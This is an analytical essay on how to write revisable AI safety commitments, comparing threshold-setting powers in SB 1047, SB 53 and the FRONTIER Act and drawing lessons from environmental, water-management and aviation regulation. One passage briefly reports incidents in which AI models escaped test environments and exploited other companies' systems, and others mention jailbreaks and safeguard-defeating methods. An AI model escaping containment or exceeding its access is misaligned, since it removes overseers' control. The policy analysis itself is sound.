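Under the earlier cost model, reviewing the parts of a commitment on separate schedules can lower the total cost. Suppose that checking the numbers costs 0.25, they go wrong once every two years, and each year with wrong numbers costs 4. The best interval is √(2 × 0.25/(0.5 × 4)), or six months, at a total cost of 1 a year. Reviewing the duty itself costs 1.8, but the duty goes wrong only once in 20 years, and each year with the wrong duty costs 8. Its best interval is three years, at a total cost of 1.2 a year. If one review has to cover both, the best interval is about 16 months, and the combined cost rises from 2.2 to 3.1 a year. These figures are invented, but separate reviews save whenever one part of a rule goes out of date much faster than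 another.

### Who may change the numbers

Quantitative thresholds are the part of a commitment that most needs to be revisable. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment from a legal research institute, warns that they are particularly likely to become obsolete. Three American texts start from the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but each gives different people the power to change it.

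The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have had the Government Operations Agency reset the compute thresholds by regulation, upward or downward, every year from January 2027. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation. If the agency had adopted no regulation, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

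The bill also exempted any model that cost $100 million or less to train, an amount that rose only with inflation and that the agency could not change. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, presented this as a reassurance that only new legislation could bring cheaper models under the law. But as computing prices fell, the exemption would have covered models trained with more compute. If a run of 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024, and cloud prices fell as fast as chip performance per dollar improved, the same run would cost about $45 million by 2026. Every model trained with less than about 2.2 × 10^26 operations would then be exempt, so lowering the compute threshold would not bring any more models under the law.

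Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in the veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". SB 53, which he signed a year later, is less able to do so than its earlier drafts, which let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes legislators made to answer opponents. The Department of Technology instead sends the legislature annual recommendations on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt them.

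The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page closed public input on 1 June 2026. The state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August, and there was no public sign of the report by early December. Even if it arrives on time, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the public input closed. At fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute increases about 13-fold in that time. (The legislature can act faster with a two-thirds vote.)

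The Department of Technology must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that tell developers before training whether the law applies to them. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, whereas developers can't run a capability test until the model exists. The department will therefore probably recommend keeping some compute threshold, even if capability would be the better measure of danger.

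The federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, publish the conclusion with reasons, and give at least 180 days' notice of an increase. Under the bill, the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the Under Secretary cannot do.

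This could become a serious gap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Only Congress could lower the threshold to match, and the bill's preemption would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit or reporting duties. The restriction protects small developers from an agency that wants to extend its reach, but they need less protection than it gives them, because the heaviest duties already apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

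| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the compute threshold | A state agency, with a board's approval | The legislature, after advice from a state department | The Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Direction | Up or down | Up or down | Up only |
| Review | Every year from 2027 | Every year from 2027 | At least every two years |
| If nobody acts | 10^26 stays | 10^26 stays | 10^26 stays |

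SB 1047 had the best arrangement of the three, apart from its dollar floor, although nobody has tried it. A bill in Congress would draw on an agency's expertise, but revisions would still be slow because they would need legislative approval. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the most advanced systems, but both houses would have to approve it by joint resolution.

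A power to revise is also of little use without staff to exercise it. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of regulations, but the post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill hardly provides for the office that would write them.

### Planned adaptation

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen named this kind of design "planned adaptation" in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010). A program qualifies if the regulator commits in advance to reopening the rule and works to produce the knowledge needed to revise it. McCray and colleagues surveyed US environmental, health and safety regulation and found only a handful of programs that did both. Many rules had review dates, but regulators who review a rule without new evidence mostly repeat the original argument.

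One example is the federal limit on fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. When the EPA first limited fine particles in 1997, industry attacked the studies behind the decision. Congress then paid for a large research program, and an independent institute reanalyzed the two main studies and confirmed their findings. The EPA tightened the daily limit in 2006 and the annual limit in 2012 and again in 2024.

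The first of those revisions took nine years instead of five, and the limits are still politically contested. In November 2025, under a new administration, the EPA asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit, which would spare the agency a new review of the science. Still, an agency that wants a weaker limit has to overcome a large body of evidence that the program itself produced.

SB 53 meets both of McCray and colleagues' conditions on paper. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way out of a dilemma in which acting too soon entrenches bad policy and waiting leaves society exposed. Developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and legislators can use that information to write better rules.

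The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must start publishing summaries of them on 1 January 2027, the same day that the Department of Technology's recommendations fall due. In the first year, the department therefore cannot draw on a published summary when it advises on which developers should have to report. Developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally are confidential, and by law only officials with a specific need to know may see them. A drafter could avoid the first problem by making the evidence due six months before the review, and the second by naming the reviewers among those who may see the confidential summaries.

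The larger revision is coming from an executive order rather than the annual review. This resembles what happened to the EU AI Act. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), California published recommendations on 18 November 2026 for state-set safety standards, ongoing outside oversight, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems. The incidents supplied evidence for changing the law, as planned adaptation requires, but did so before the scheduled review.

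### Adaptive policy pathways

A review can also come too late because the next measure takes years to prepare. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using long-term water management in the Rhine delta as an example.

Planners first identify the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objective. A barrier built for half a meter of sea-level rise fails at half a meter, whenever that happens. Haasnoot and colleagues call this point of failure an adaptation tipping point. Planners then use climate scenarios to estimate a range of dates for it, perhaps 2050 in one scenario and 2100 in another. Next, they map which measures could follow when one fails and which would be dead ends. They choose a route, take the steps it requires now, and monitor indicators that show when to switch routes.

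The method separates identifying a limit from predicting when it will be reached, two judgments that drafters often mix together. Engineers may know quite well what a barrier can withstand while nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Similarly, METR could say that its tasks became unreliable above 16 hours with more confidence than it could have predicted when AI models would reach that point.

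When to start on a replacement measure depends on how long it takes to prepare. Work should begin when the indicator reaches M/g^L, where M is the level at which the present measure fails, g is the factor by which the indicator grows each year, and L is the number of years the replacement takes to prepare. Suppose a new set of tasks takes nine months to build, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 131 days. That length grows by a factor of 4.3 in nine months, so work on a successor to a test that fails at 16 hours should begin when models can complete tasks of a little under four hours.

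The map helps identify steps that can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights. A commitment can set light conditions for a model that stays on its developer's servers and still require much stronger evidence before anyone publishes the weights.

One weakness of using pathways for AI rather than for sea levels is that developers can respond to the plan. A developer who knows which score triggers a burdensome duty has a reason to stay just below it. Drafters should therefore use several indicators and have someone other than the developer measure at least one.

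### Event triggers in aviation software

Aircraft software shows how a commitment can stay current without an expiry date. Aircraft makers use software tools to write or check the code that flies the plane. If nobody checks a tool's output in some other way, the maker must first show that the tool can be trusted, a process called qualification. The rules are in DO-330, a standard published by the US body RTCA in 2011 and recognized by aviation authorities. It has five levels of rigor, and the level depends on how the maker uses the tool and how much harm an error could do.

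A tool stays qualified as long as the tool itself, its computing environment and the maker's use of it stay the same. When one of these changes, the maker has to analyze what the change could affect and redo that part of the evidence. A tool qualified for the cabin lighting does not automatically qualify for the flight controls, even if its code has not changed.

The same three triggers fit a safety argument for an AI model. Retraining changes the tool, giving the model internet access changes its environment, and letting staff rely on a research model for security work changes its use. That last change is why it makes sense for OpenAI to review a model before staff begin using it. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, a new fine-tuning option, a new feature or the release of weights can count as a substantial modification, which requires the developer to publish a new transparency report. The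 bill also revokes a verification organization's license if technology makes its methods obsolete. When applying for the license, the organization must explain how it will keep those methods current.

Analyzing the effect of a change is much harder for a model than for a conventional program. Engineers can trace which functions a new line of code touches, but retraining may alter a model's behavior anywhere, so most of the tests need repeating. Models, unlike aviation tools, also face attackers. Someone may find a new way around a model's safeguards even if the model, its environment and its use haven't changed, so an AI commitment also needs a review trigger for discoveries by outsiders. Small changes can also add up without triggering a review. A backstop date deals with this by requiring a review after a significant change or after six months, whichever comes first.

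### Making a commitment hard to weaken

People who can revise a commitment quickly can also weaken it quickly, and they are most tempted to do so just before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it came due. The change may have been right, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it was made to fix a flaw in the standard or to make the standard easier to meet.

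Publishing the reasons for a change helps a little. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. Both let the developer explain the change after making it. Publishing the justification 30 days before a loosening takes effect would give critics time to object, and a tightening could still take effect at once.

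Outside approval is stronger if the outsiders are independent. SB 1047's board would have included experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and no member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But whoever appointed a member could have removed them at any time, and the governor would have appointed five of the nine. A governor who wanted to please the industry could therefore have influenced the board more easily than the industry itself could. Fixed terms would have been an easy improvement.

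The comparison with bank buffers suggested that an AI rule should be easier to tighten than to loosen, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose an unnecessary safeguard does 1 unit of harm a year and the lack of a necessary one does 20. The safeguard is then worth having whenever the chance that it is necessary exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A regulator can reasonably impose it on a well-founded suspicion, but should remove it only when more than 95% confident that it isn't needed. For example, tightening could require 30 days' notice, while loosening could require 180 days' notice, published evidence and a board's approval. The FRONTIER Act does the reverse, because it allows thresholds to be raised, which loosens the rule, but never lowered.

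Loosening must remain possible, though. Officials have kept reviewing the $10,000 threshold for cash reports without ever raising it, so inflation has reduced its real value. A useful compromise is to apply any loosening only to models whose training begins after the change. This frees developers from obsolete requirements but prevents anyone from removing a safeguard to release a finished model.

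### Capture, uncertainty and accountability

Coffee's account of financial regulation suggests an objection to making parts of a commitment revisable. Each review gives an industry another chance to lobby, usually after the public has stopped paying attention, so a rule that is open to revision may become weaker than one that is hard to change.

The history of SB 53 complicates the objection, because lobbying also works on legislatures. Before the bill passed, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Putting the numbers in a statute protects them only after the vote. The sensible response to capture is to limit what a review can change. If an agency can change a threshold but not the duty, companies can still do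 harm by persuading it to raise the threshold, but they can't get it to exempt everyone.

Companies complain that they cannot plan around changing numbers. Pindyck's work on investment supports them, but a law can reduce the difficulty by limiting how far and how fast the numbers can change. A developer could accept a threshold that moves by no more than a factor of ten a year, as long as the rules in force when a training run begins apply to that run. The law would need an exception for tightening the rules after a dangerous discovery. This leaves developers with some uncertainty, which is unavoidable because no law can guarantee that a model won't turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

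The accountability objection is harder to answer. Anthropic issued nine main versions of its policy in less than three years, so anyone checking whether the company kept its commitments must first work out which version applied. SB 53 makes this somewhat easier, because a large developer must comply with its published framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, so outsiders can hold it only to the current text, even if they relied on a different promise a year earlier.

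Minimum requirements that the developer does not control would fix most of this. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set such requirements for frameworks and review them every year, and California's November recommendations would give the state a similar role. A purely voluntary policy has no comparable remedy. A public log and an archive of old versions let people see when a developer weakens a commitment, but they cannot prevent it.

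### A worked example: biological misuse

In a hypothetical law, the one lasting duty is not to release a model that could substantially help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon, unless safeguards reliably block that help. An agency sets the numbers, and an outside board with fixed terms must approve any loosening.

| Clock | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | None for the duty | The weapon will be as deadly in ten years as it is today |
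| Start date | Tests after 60 days, safeguards after six months | Usable tests exist; some developers still have to build filters |
| Coverage | A quick screening test above 10^24 operations, full tests above 10^25 | A given capability needs less compute each year |
| Review date | Every six months for the numbers and tests, every five years for the duty | The numbers age much faster |
| Event triggers | A new model, new tools or access, release of weights, or a method that defeats the safeguards | Each can undo the evidence at once |
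| Revision lag | 30 days to tighten, 180 days to loosen | An unnecessary safeguard costs less than a missing one |
| Default | Thresholds stay, but a test expires unless the agency reapproves it | A stale test gives false comfort |

By default, if the agency does not reapprove a test within six months, developers can no longer use a reassuring result on it to avoid safeguards. Inaction by the agency therefore leaves more protection in place and gives developers a reason to help build better tests. The burden falls on developers of harmless models, especially those who publish weights, because a filter does little once users can remove it. For them, a delay by the agency would amount to a ban, so the law should entitle any developer to an individual decision within 30 days.

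Suppose that in the ninth month, a start-up finds a much more efficient training method. It uses 6 × 10^24 operations to train a model with abilities that used to take 10^26. The model falls below the threshold for full tests but must still take the screening test before release, and it does not pass. The start-up must add safeguards or hold the model back, and the agency lowers the main threshold on 30 days' notice. The law would fail if the new method were so efficient that the model fell below 10^24 operations, or if the screening test did not measure the danger. In either case, the trigger for discoveries by outsiders would apply only after release, which is too late if the weights are public.

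In the second test, the legislature deadlocks for two years. The duty continues and the agency keeps adjusting the numbers and tests, but it cannot raise the maximum fine or extend the law to companies that make DNA to order.

| Design | Efficient model in month nine | Two-year deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Same duty, with a single threshold of 10^25 fixed in the statute | No duty applies until the legislature acts | The threshold stands still while the compute needed for a given capability falls 9- to 100-fold |
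| The same law with a three-year expiry date | The same gap | The duty may lapse altogether |
| Duty in the statute, numbers with the agency | The screening test catches the model | The duty and the numbers keep working; fines and powers stay as they were |

The deadlock is more dangerous if it also stops the agency's funding. With nobody to move the thresholds, a capability that needed 10^25 operations at the start would need about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years at the threefold rate, which the screening test would just catch. At the tenfold rate it would need 10^23, and the test would miss it. The tests would also expire, so models above the thresholds would need safeguards regardless of their test results. Permanent fees, which the agency could collect without a yearly vote, would be a cheap precaution.

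### Signs of a wrong horizon

Repeated last-minute extensions are the most visible sign of a problem with the term. They may mean that the term is too short for the work, as it was for Europe's high-risk AI rules. A longer term then helps if someone uses the time to finish the work. With CISA 2015, the expiry date itself is the problem, and a longer term would only postpone the next standoff. Before changing a date, a drafter should find out whether the same obstacle would remain on the new date.

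A review interval is too long for the technology if a developer regularly ships a new model before the results on the last one arrive, or if several models in a row score near the maximum. At each review, the agency in the worked example could publish how many new models had appeared since the last review and on how many of its tests the best model had scored near the maximum. If that is true of most tests, shortening the interval without replacing them would only produce the same uninformative results more often.

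A threshold can miss risky models and cover harmless ones at the same time. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that only a few models exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raised the opposite concern, that the threshold could eventually cover too many developers. The number of models above a threshold doesn't show which problem is worse. The threshold is probably too low if nearly every model above it proves harmless in testing, and it is too high if serious incidents increasingly involve models below it.

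The second of these signs will be hard to see in California. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents with their frontier models but only encourages them to report incidents with smaller ones, and it does not cover companies that have never trained a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. Legislators would know when this had happened if developers had to file short incident reports on those models.
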